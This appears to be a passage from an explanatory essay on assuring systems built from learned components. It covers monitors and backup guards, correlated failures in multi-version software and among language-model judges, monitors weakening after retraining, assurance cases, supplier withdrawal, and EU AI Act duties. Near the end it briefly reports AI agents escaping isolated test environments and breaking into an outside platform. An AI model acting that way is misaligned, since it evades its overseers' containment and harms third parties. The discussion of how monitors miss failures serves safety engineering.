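A related kind of monitor checks whether the current input resembles the component's training data. It might measure how far the network's intermediate values are from those for the training examples, or use the network's own estimate of its confidence. The 2021 safety-argument templates by Bloomfield and colleagues cover a method of the second kind, in which the network learns to produce a confidence value that can help identify unfamiliar inputs.

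How useful the monitor is depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs it detects and the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags. Raising the alarm threshold lowers both. Researchers often compare monitors at the threshold where each accepts 95% of familiar inputs, a false alarm rate of 5%.

That rate would be fine at the checkout, where sending 5% of ordinary fruit to the cashier means keying in one extra code for every twenty items. In a car that examines ten images a second, the same rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor detects 95% of those. In a million images, it would flag 95 unfamiliar ones and about 50,000 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine. Even a guard that brakes wrongly in one of every ten million checks would cause dozens of needless stops a day in a large taxi fleet, and this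 monitor's false alarm rate is 500,000 times higher.

A car could react less readily to the alarm, for instance by slowing down only after several alarms in a row. That would filter out many isolated false alarms, but successive images are so alike that one odd-looking road sign could still trigger a series. Waiting also uses up time the car may need for braking.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can also miss mistakes on familiar ones. The fruit camera mostly confuses fruits that look alike, and its developers probably trained it on plenty of lemons and limes. If a fifth of its mistakes involve unfamiliar fruit, a monitor that detects 95% of unfamiliar fruit would prevent 19% of the mistakes. And since the monitor usually depends on what a network has learned, its detection rate on test images is weak evidence of how well it will detect kinds of unfamiliar input that the testers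 did not think of. Engineers can use these monitors to reduce demands on a backup guard, but they would need other evidence before replacing the guard with a monitor.

### How much a last-second guard needs to know

Bloomfield and Rushby also present a more optimistic view of crude guards. Accidents can develop in many ways, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so the guard doesn't need to determine how the danger arose. One simple guard or a small set of guards may be enough if engineers can assure that they will always choose and carry out the right emergency response.

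Volvo's simulation is a good answer to the complaint that a simple guard cannot recognise every kind of accident. The braking system only had to detect a woman in the car's path on a dark road, whatever her reason for crossing away from a crosswalk.

The argument simplifies the choice of response more than it simplifies perception. The truck that mistook a shadow for an obstacle would have been right to stop for a real one. When the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, the right response was to stay where it was, but the taxi first had to detect that someone was underneath it. A guard that waits until the last second also has to be right the first time, because it has no time to collect more evidence.

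How far the argument applies depends on speed and on the consequences of an unnecessary stop. At walking pace, about one metre per second, the hospital cart might need a metre to stop. A laser scanner can detect whether anything is within that distance without identifying it, and a needless stop delays the cart by a few seconds. The cart would still need a sensor pointed at the floor to detect stairs, but that sensor also only has to measure distance. A car at 62 mph has to detect a stopped vehicle 62 metres away and ignore the shadow of a bridge, and every needless stop could cause a rear-end collision.

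## Whether separately built components fail on the same inputs

Designers who can't avoid learned perception can add a second perception system to catch the first one's mistakes, as several of Bloomfield and Rushby's architectures do. How much this helps depends on how often both systems are wrong about the same thing. Suppose each fails on one demand in 1,000. Both will fail together on one demand in a million only if their failures are independent, which means that learning that one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other has. If they always failed together, the second would add nothing, and the figure would still be one in 1,000.

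Software engineers faced this question long before machine learning became common. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's answer. Some advocates thought the voting would allow each program to be tested less than usual, and one suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

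Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

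The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than that. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one California program failed in all of those cases, although it failed in fewer than one case in 1,000 overall. As a guard for the Virginia program, the California program would have had a coverage of zero. But it shared no failures with another Virginia program, which failed 53 times.

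Many of the shared failures came from natural mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson found nothing in the specification that would have misled the students.

### The criticism

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, the first author of the 2004 taxonomy, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment with six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

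Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In their own programs, some of the faults behind shared failures seemed unrelated. They also cite a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which found that the failures were not independent. That study used a process close to the critics', and one of the critics was on its team.

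Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors, so failures with different wrong outputs shouldn't count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. Which side is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. An aircraft's flight controls can't stop in flight, but a Swedish railway system turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed, so different wrong answers would have delayed trains without endangering them.

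Diversity still improved average reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A majority vote among three of their programs failed in about 0.004% of cases on average, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of these three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. They also report that every controlled experiment they know of found an average improvement.

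### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why even teams with no contact produce programs that fail together. Imagine all the programs that different programmers might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs gives

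P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product of the individual failure probabilities. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, it makes joint failures more common than the product alone would give. Keeping the teams further apart does not remove this effect, because the formula already assumes that they work separately.

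Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each component fails on them with probability 0.1. On the rest, each fails with probability 0.0001:

| | Hard inputs | Other inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance that one component fails | 0.1 | 0.0001 | about 0.0011 |
| Chance that both fail | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | about 0.0001 |

Each component fails about 0.11% of the time. They fail together about 100 times in a million, some 80 times as often as the roughly 1.2 in a million expected if their failures were independent.

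If the second component acts as a guard, it misses 0.11% of all inputs but about 9% of those where the primary component fails, because most of the primary's failures are on hard inputs. Adding the guard reduces the system's dependence on the primary component from 1 to about 0.09. If the two components failed independently, it would fall to about 0.001. As in the checkout example, a test that plants failures at random would overstate the guard's coverage.

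In this example, eliminating every failure on the other inputs would barely change the number of joint failures. Halving each component's failure rate on the hard inputs would cut joint failures to a quarter, and keeping half of the hard inputs out of the operational design domain would cut them by half. Adding a third component of the same kind would remove about 90% of joint failures, rather than the 99.9% expected if the components failed independently.

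Eckhardt and Lee work through a similar case for majority voting, with programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. A designer who assumed independent failures would use five programs to get below one failure in a billion, but would need seventeen under their model. Adding programs can also make the system worse, because if 60% of programs fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to produce the wrong answer.

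The model describes an average over all the pairs that teams might build, and a particular pair can be far better or worse, as the California program was with its two Virginia partners. Littlewood and colleagues note that nobody can estimate the difficulties for a new system in advance, since that would take many separately written programs. They conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the actual pair. But the limits of testing apply to this measurement too. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need.

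### Making the components differ on purpose

Separate teams may still choose similar methods. A project can require them to use different ones, such as different programming languages, as Airbus did for the A320's flight controls. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later model by Littlewood and Miller in which the difficulty of an input depends on the method, so an input that is hard for one component may be easy for the other.

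In the example, suppose 1% of inputs are still hard for each component, but no input is hard for both. The components then fail together about once in 5 million demands, which is about six times less often than if their failures were independent. But if they share even a twentieth of their hard inputs, joint failures rise to about 5 in a million demands, four times the rate under independence.

Components that use different physical principles should fail on fewer of the same inputs. A camera struggles in the dark and a radar doesn't, so a car with one of each should meet fewer situations that are hard for both sensors than a car with two cameras. But neither sensor reliably detects a child hidden behind a parked van.

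Diversity also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements. Airbus used diverse software, but did not need credit for the diversity to get its aircraft certified.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Separately trained components are likely to find the same inputs hard. If two companies train fruit cameras on the same public photographs, both cameras may confuse the same limes and lemons, and any wrong labels in the collection will mislead both. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend diversity to reduce the trust that a driverless car places in any one learned component. They warn engineers not to assume that components fail independently, and advise using experimental data, where possible, on how often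 failures coincide.

Data on shared failures are easy to collect for components that fail fairly often. Suppose two cameras each misidentify 100 of the same 100,000 photographs. If their errors were independent, they would share a mistake in only about one such trial in ten. If they share 20, each camera would fail to catch about a fifth of the other's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If models picked among three wrong options at random, they would agree a third of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a survey of more than 350 models in which the agreement rate was 60% on some benchmarks.

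This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. It matters most for a system that compares two answers and raises an alarm if they differ. If two components are both wrong on the same 100 inputs in a million and give the same answer on 60 of them, the comparison catches the other 40. The system would also raise an alarm whenever only one component was wrong, which would happen about 2,000 times in a million in the example above.

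*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that errors are substantially more correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. The measure accounts for accurate models agreeing more often because they are right. But it treats all wrong answers as equal, and better models may tend to choose the ones closer to the truth. If a benchmark's answer key contains mistakes, good models may also be marked wrong together for correct answers. The finding is still a reason not to choose a guard by its accuracy alone. An owner should compare candidates on the primary component's actual failures.

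Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap code from language models has led people to experiment again with writing many versions of a program. If one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was with the students' programs.

### Models that judge other models

Developers often use language models to judge the output of other models, and sometimes put several judges on a panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges on a panel of ten. A correlation of 0 means that errors coincide no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always coincide. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result, where n is the number of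 judges and r the average correlation:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By this formula, no number of such judges would be worth more than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence didn't support that conclusion.

A correlation of 0.21 can be serious for a guard. If two components each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation r, the chance that one fails when the other does is p + r × (1 − p), which is roughly r when failures are rare. The two components in the worked example have a correlation of 0.09, so the guard misses 9% of the primary's failures. With a correlation of 0.21, it would miss about 21%. The judges' correlation doesn't directly give a guard's miss rate, because it was measured between judges, not between a judge and the model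 being judged.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge outperformed the panel because, within the panel, its vote counted no more than those of weaker judges that repeated each other's mistakes. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 study in which panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. The number of judges in a panel is therefore a poor guide to how well it performs.

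Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds made correlated errors, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier. One decision model's vendor warns that it may read negation too literally, but language models explicitly told to pay attention to negation still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. The researchers can't tell whether the cause is shared training, unstated grading conventions or something else. Human raters also disagreed on some items, so not every shared "error" is clearly wrong.

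Hossain and colleagues suggest checking judges against a small set of trusted examples to estimate their accuracy and find the mistakes they share. An owner can do the same for a guard, although a small set will contain few examples of rare failures.

### When the primary component improves

Retraining can change which failures reach the guard. When the supermarket retrained its camera, the cashier's coverage fell but customers were no worse off. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that triggers emergency action. They found that improving the controller could also make the monitor less effective, and in some cases more training made the controller safer but the car less safe overall.

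An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a car's monitor catches 99% of obvious dangers and half of subtle ones:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious dangers the controller causes | 900 | 200 |
| Subtle dangers the controller causes | 100 | 150 |
| Monitor's coverage | about 94% | about 78% |
| Accidents | 59 | 77 |

The controller now causes 65% fewer dangers, but the car has about 30% more accidents. A developer who tested only the controller would have approved the update. The result comes from a simulation and shows that such updates are possible, not that they are common.

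*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes two measures that show this. The safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, and the residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place. In the example, counting accidents, the safety gain falls from 941 to 273 and the residual hazard rises from 59 to 77. A fall in safety gain could just mean that a better controller leaves fewer accidents for the monitor to prevent, so a developer should check the residual hazard after each update.

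The choice of training data can also lower coverage. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends retraining on the inputs that a monitor flags as unsafe, to make the system safer in the long run. This is reasonable, but the monitor already catches those inputs, so training on them removes failures that would have caused few accidents and may leave in place the failures the monitor misses. Developers should therefore also label a sample of the inputs that the monitor accepted, preferably using a different sensor or human reviewers.

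### Diversity in front of a final guard

Diversity is easier to justify in the layered designs that Bloomfield and Rushby propose, where the last layer is a conventional, assured guard. In the worked example, the primary component alone would trigger the last guard about 1,100 times in a million demands. With the second component in between, this falls to about 100. If the last guard is an emergency stop on a hospital cart, real steering failures cause abrupt stops about one-eleventh as often.

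Almost all of the remaining calls come from the hard inputs, so engineers have to make sure the last guard works on those. A distance scanner may work as well in a cluttered corridor as in an empty one. But if it works poorly in the same places as the learned components, it will miss a larger share of the calls it now gets.

Since the safety claim depends on the last guard, engineers can design that guard to handle all 1,100 calls. If the two learned components share most of their failures, the cart stops more often than the engineers hoped but is still as safe as they claimed. But when a language model's only guard is another language model, any failure the two share reaches the user.

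## Who accepts the dependence, and on what grounds

A user harmed in this way has probably never agreed to depend on either model. The company that built the product made that decision, perhaps without noticing. The person who accepts the dependence is often not the one who bears the risk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that scores loan applicants. The loan officer risks lending to someone who later defaults, while the applicants risk losing a loan they deserve and may have no choice about whether the lender uses the model. The woman killed in Tempe had no say in Uber's decision to test its car there.

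Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "risk owner" for whoever is responsible for dealing with a system's hazards. A risk owner can accept a dependence for other people, but needs grounds those people could examine.

### Trust, contracts and reliance

Jacovi and colleagues define trust from the user's side. A person trusts an AI model to keep a contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept vulnerability to what the model does. Vulnerability means the person knows something bad could happen. The contract can be any behaviour the person expects, but it has to be explicit. For the fruit camera, it might be "no more than 9 wrong names in 100,000 items".

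Accuracy is only one possible contract. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time. If an explanation shows which kinds of cases the model usually gets right, users can trust it on those cases, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

Philosophers usually set stricter conditions for trust. Annette Baier, in *Trust*, describes it as a belief in other people's goodwill and competence, which makes us willing to stay in their power and leave some decisions to them. In an influential 1986 paper, she had distinguished trust from reliance on the grounds that trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his daily walk to set their clocks, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in. On this view, nobody can trust a till, because a till has no goodwill. Jacovi and colleagues partly agree, since they apply their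 definition only to machines that users treat as having intentions, and say that trust in other machines can be considered reliance.

The three notions classify some familiar cases differently:

| Case | Dependable computing | Jacovi and colleagues | Baier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has never thought about the adding program | Trust | No trust, because the owner sees no risk | Reliance at most |
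| The owner knows the camera makes mistakes, believes it meets its limit and uses it | Trust | Trust, if the owner treats the camera as having intentions | Reliance |
| Staff consider a system bad but have to use it | Unwilling trust | Neither trust nor distrust | No trust |
| The owner leaves the week's takings with a friend | Trust | Not covered | Trust |

Jacovi and colleagues define distrust as refusing to be vulnerable because one thinks the model can't keep its contract. In the third case, staff think this but cannot refuse, so they fit neither the definition of trust nor that of distrust. The engineering definition covers them, which is useful because many people depend on systems they did not choose.

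### Whether assurance can replace trust

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that contractual trust in AI is a matter of assurance. They begin with security specialist Bruce Schneier's distinction between interpersonal and social trust. We trust a friend to post a letter because we know the friend's character, but we trust the postal service to deliver it because management, rules and laws constrain the service. People tend to trust a chatbot as they would a friend because it writes like a person. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this inappropriate, since nobody can predict when the mechanisms behind the chatbot's good behaviour will fail.

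Bloomfield and Rushby treat the rules behind social trust as a contract, any breach of the contract as a hazard, and vulnerability as the harm a breach does to the person who trusts. To show that a system deserves contractual trust, engineers have to show that breaches are rare enough, which is ordinary assurance with the contract as the requirements.

A philosopher who follows Baier would reply that the argument leaves out goodwill and discretion. Patients, for example, often trust a doctor to handle situations that no contract could list in advance. The argument also doesn't account for betrayal, since it defines a breach only as a failure with harmful consequences.

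For the fruit camera, this loses almost nothing. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because people do leave decisions to it. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that contracts are harder to write for such systems. One model for a general contract is the list of principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, which includes choosing the less harmful response. Bloomfield and Rushby would want an outside guard to enforce such a contract. But a guard can't determine whether someone who asks for help rewriting a text is improving their English or hiding plagiarism. They conclude that guards with such general rules cannot provide assurance. Their argument therefore works best for systems with a specific job.

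Even there, assurance can show how rarely the camera will fail, but somebody still has to decide whether that is rare enough to accept depending on it.

### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that the trust would change if someone changed the model's ability to keep its contract.

This test separates the two designers who left out the second adding program, one after studying a mathematical proof and the other by oversight. If the first program had been wrong, the proof would have failed and the designer who studied it would have added protection. The designer who overlooked the second program would still have left it out. That designer's trust is unwarranted, even though the till works just as well.

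Jacovi and colleagues suggest a practical version of the test, in which an experimenter measures how much people trust a model, makes the model worse or better, and measures their trust again. The supermarket could do this in a practice session by making the camera less accurate and recording whether the cashier checks its guesses more carefully. If the cashier checks them no differently, the cashier's approval doesn't depend on how good the guesses are. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which a tool's interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy, and research in which even data scientists came to trust models without good grounds.

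Jacovi and colleagues divide the grounds for warranted trust into two kinds. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reaches its answers and finding that this matches one's idea of good reasoning. Someone who knows nothing about the subject has no such idea, so a simple explanation is not enough for them. Extrinsic trust comes from tests, records of use or an expert's opinion. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the evaluation, because it is only as good as the match between the evaluation and the cases the user will meet.

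An expert who approves a model may bear none of the risk. The loan applicants in the earlier example would then depend on the expert's judgment as well as the model, so they have an interest in a written record of the expert's reasons.

### How an assurance case records acceptance

In safety engineering, that record is usually an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. A short case for the checkout might look like this:

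- **Main claim:** at most one item in a million gets a wrong price.
- **Camera:** it gives at most 9 wrong names in 100,000 items. The evidence is an error-free test on about 33,000 photographs held back from training.
- **Cashier:** the cashier catches 99% of the wrong names. The evidence is a trial with planted mistakes like the ones the camera really makes.
- **Price list:** at most one item in ten million has an old price. The evidence is a record of regular price checks.
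- **Argument:** 0.00009 × 0.01 + 0.0000001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to challenge every step. A reviewer might ask whether the photographs include summer fruit, or whether the cashier knew about the trial. The developers also have to look for hazards the case has missed. One established method is to ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, analysts may also need to consider outputs that are lies, or that are biased or offensive.

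The claim about the camera is the assurance credit given to the learned component in the case. Without that credit, the case supports an error rate no lower than about one wrong price in a hundred, so an owner who signs the full case places a definite amount of trust in the camera.

How much credit is reasonable depends on the stakes. For modest risks, Bloomfield and Rushby think testing and experience in use can support a plausible case with only a little analysis of the design. As the stakes rise, analysis has to provide more of the evidence. When analysis is infeasible, as it is for many AI systems, guards and other protective parts of the architecture have to compensate for the missing analysis.

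A conventional assurance case also has to show that any part of the system not needed to meet its requirements is harmless, a property Bloomfield and Rushby call innocuity. Their example is a program that needs a few trigonometric functions but includes the whole library. A general-purpose language model has far more unneeded abilities. A shop may need it only to sort complaints, but it can also write software and imitate a customer. Nobody can show that every unneeded ability is harmless, so the shop has to keep those abilities from having any effect, for example by accepting only four possible answers from the model.

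### When to withdraw acceptance

If the stated grounds for accepting a dependence fail, the owner should withdraw the acceptance. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators for self-driving cars that help the owner notice such a failure. Each indicator has a threshold that shows whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for these indicators.

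Wrong prices are too rare to be a good indicator at the checkout. Even if the camera's error rate tripled, customers would pay only about one wrong price in every 350,000 items. The cashier's corrections are much more frequent, and at the accepted error rate the cashier should correct about 9 names in 100,000 items. If the owner decides to stop using the camera when that number reaches 18, a camera that still meets its limit would reach it by chance in about 0.5% of batches of 100,000 items. A camera whose error rate had tripled would reach it in about 97% of them.

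However, the number of corrections also falls if the cashier becomes careless, which makes the camera seem to improve. The manager would have to keep planting a few mistakes to check that the cashier still notices them.

Corrections are a leading indicator because they reveal trouble before customers pay wrong prices, while customer complaints are a lagging indicator of how well things have gone so far. Some assurance cases include live measurements and adjust the stated confidence while the system runs. Bloomfield and Rushby add that if trouble with a lesser claim casts doubt on the main one, the case was deficient from the start. The owner would then have to find the mistake in the argument as well as replace the camera.

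### Software of uncertain pedigree

Long before language models, engineers had to accept components they could not fully examine. They call ready-made software "commercial off-the-shelf" (COTS), and they call it "software of uncertain pedigree" (SOUP) if nobody can establish how it was developed. Bloomfield and Rushby say their methods for AI are very similar to those engineers developed for using such software in critical systems. The builder relies mainly on the parts around the component, and little or not at all on the component itself.

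The older practice also includes the requirements of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software. Manufacturers must record the exact version of each component of this kind, state what they need it to do, and check the supplier's published list of known faults.

It is harder to keep an accurate record of who accepts a dependence, and on what grounds, when a language model runs on its supplier's computers. A manufacturer that buys an operating system can keep the same copy for ten years, and its test results remain valid for that copy. The supplier of a hosted model can replace the model, change its hidden instructions or adjust the filters around it. Unless the contract fixes a version, a manufacturer's test results may describe a model that is no longer in use.

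A list of known faults is also less informative when a system's failures come from many rare faults. In an example Bloomfield and Rushby take from Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, the supplier of the first will have seen all the faults and can repair them, but the supplier of the second will have seen only about 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby think language models resemble the second system, so they expect minor failures to become rarer but see little reason to expect a significant decline in serious ones.

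### Depending on a general-purpose model

A supplier of a general-purpose model does not know what its customers will use it for. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think it is impossible to assure the model on its own. But they also say it should perhaps be more highly assured than a component with one use, because it will face many more demands. Suppose a model fails seriously once in a million demands, and 1,000 applications each send it 10,000 demands a day. There would be about ten serious failures a day across all the applications, but the builder of any one application would see one only about every 100 days and might regard it as a freak event.

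Builders may also accept more dependence as models improve. Bloomfield and Rushby fear that builders who gain confidence in a model will reduce their own checks and rely on the protections inside it, which could make their applications less dependable. This can happen without a deliberate decision, for example when a team stops reviewing outputs because the last few hundred were fine. The team's trust is then mostly unexamined.

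People who have to use the finished system often depend on it unwillingly. The British Post Office used accounts from Horizon, its faulty computer system, to prosecute people who ran its branches. Horizon's faults were hard to demonstrate conclusively, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite as a reason to treat logging as a critical function. Logs would be at least as important to someone disputing a language model's output, because there is no written rule to point to.

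### When the supplier withdraws

A supplier can also end the arrangement. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that offers programmers a choice of language models. On 28 August, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor. OpenAI proposed a cutoff date of 12 November and ruled out supplying future models. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with OpenAI.

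Cursor's dependence on OpenAI was limited. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic. Cursor also had other suppliers, including Anthropic, which promised more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). But 5% is an average, and some programmers may have used OpenAI's models for everything. They could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed several features this would not have restored, including autocomplete and agents that work in the background.

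The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI temporarily extended access, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Engadget, 2026) reported that the company had not said when the extension would end. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added its more capable Astra model. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two teams.

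Cursor relied on OpenAI for its models, and OpenAI relied on Cursor's owner to keep to the terms. When the owner changed, OpenAI decided it no longer had grounds to accept that dependence, but it accepted it again once it had stronger protections. An assurance case and its indicators are meant to achieve something similar, though here the trigger was a contract clause instead of a measurement.

The philosophers' distinction is also more useful here than it was for tills and cameras, because companies can wrong each other in ways that their software can't. Truell said that Cursor had "trusted their platform to be neutral infrastructure". OpenAI had exercised a contractual right, so on a purely contractual view it had only disappointed an expectation. Truell's words suggest something closer to a broken trust, and OpenAI described its own experience with Musk's companies in similar terms.

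A safety-critical application would need a plan for such a notice. OpenAI gave 76 days. That is long enough to test a replacement model if the builder claims at most one failure in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 failure-free tests to support with 95% confidence. A claim of one in a million takes about three million tests, or nearly 40,000 a day, and every result needs checking. The less the builder's safety argument relies on the model, the less the builder has to show about its replacement.

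### What the law requires

Law has long settled some of these questions by deciding who is held responsible for a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the Code of Hammurabi, a set of laws nearly 4,000 years old, which required a builder to be put to death if a house he had built badly collapsed and killed its owner.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that apply before a system fails. Its strictest rules for permitted uses cover high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this,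 so it allows guards as well as better training.

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management process that leaves only risks "judged to be acceptable", but the Act gives no failure rate. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to make that judgment. The duties for high-risk systems were mostly due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

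Responsibility is divided along the supply chain:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage its risks, meet the robustness duty and monitor the system after sale |
| Business that uses the system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk |
| Supplier of a component for the system | Agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs |
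| Supplier of a general-purpose model | Document the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it |

A business can become a provider without developing anything. If the supermarket turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it takes on the provider's duties for a system whose main component it cannot inspect. It can demand documentation from the model's supplier, but the documentation may not show how often the model will fail at ranking applicants. None of the duties in the table requires the supplier to keep supplying the model.

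### Rules for models or for deployed systems

The Act regulates both models and the systems built from them, and people disagree about which deserves more attention. In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby urge governments to focus on the deployed system and its use, because the harm a failure can do, and therefore the failure rate society can accept, depends on the application. They want regulators to encourage assurance cases for whole systems, which would extend the "model cards" in which developers describe a model's performance. They also want rules that require or reward outside monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, especially where risks are high.

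They harshly criticize regulators concerned with existential threats for devoting much of their attention to trivial tests and to protections inside the models. They see the emphasis on speculative long-term risks as a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture, serving the industry instead of the public.

Supporters of rules for models can point out that some hazards don't depend on the application. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help an attacker through almost any product that gives access to it. Bloomfield and Rushby give this example themselves, and say that such harms may come from what a system can do rather than from a failure. Making thousands of builders guard against the same ability separately would be inefficient, and an attacker could choose the builder with the weakest safeguards.

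Harm can also occur before a product is deployed. Engadget reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from testing environments that were supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that applied only to products on the market would not have covered those tests. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that a testing environment is also a system, with OpenAI as its risk owner. That is reasonable, but a rule based on it would in practice regulate the model's developer.

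Rules for models and rules for systems suit different claims. No test of a model alone can show that a checkout charges at most one wrong price in a million, because the error rate also depends on the cashier and the price list. But a builder cannot assess a hosted model's capabilities as thoroughly as its developer can. Rules for systems also depend partly on rules for models. Bloomfield and Rushby ask model developers to give application builders access to assurance evidence and ways to connect outside checks. A legal duty to provide these, and to give notice before a model changes, would let builders justify relying on the model in their assurance cases. Without that evidence, a builder has to rely on its own tests and on the parts of the system it controls.
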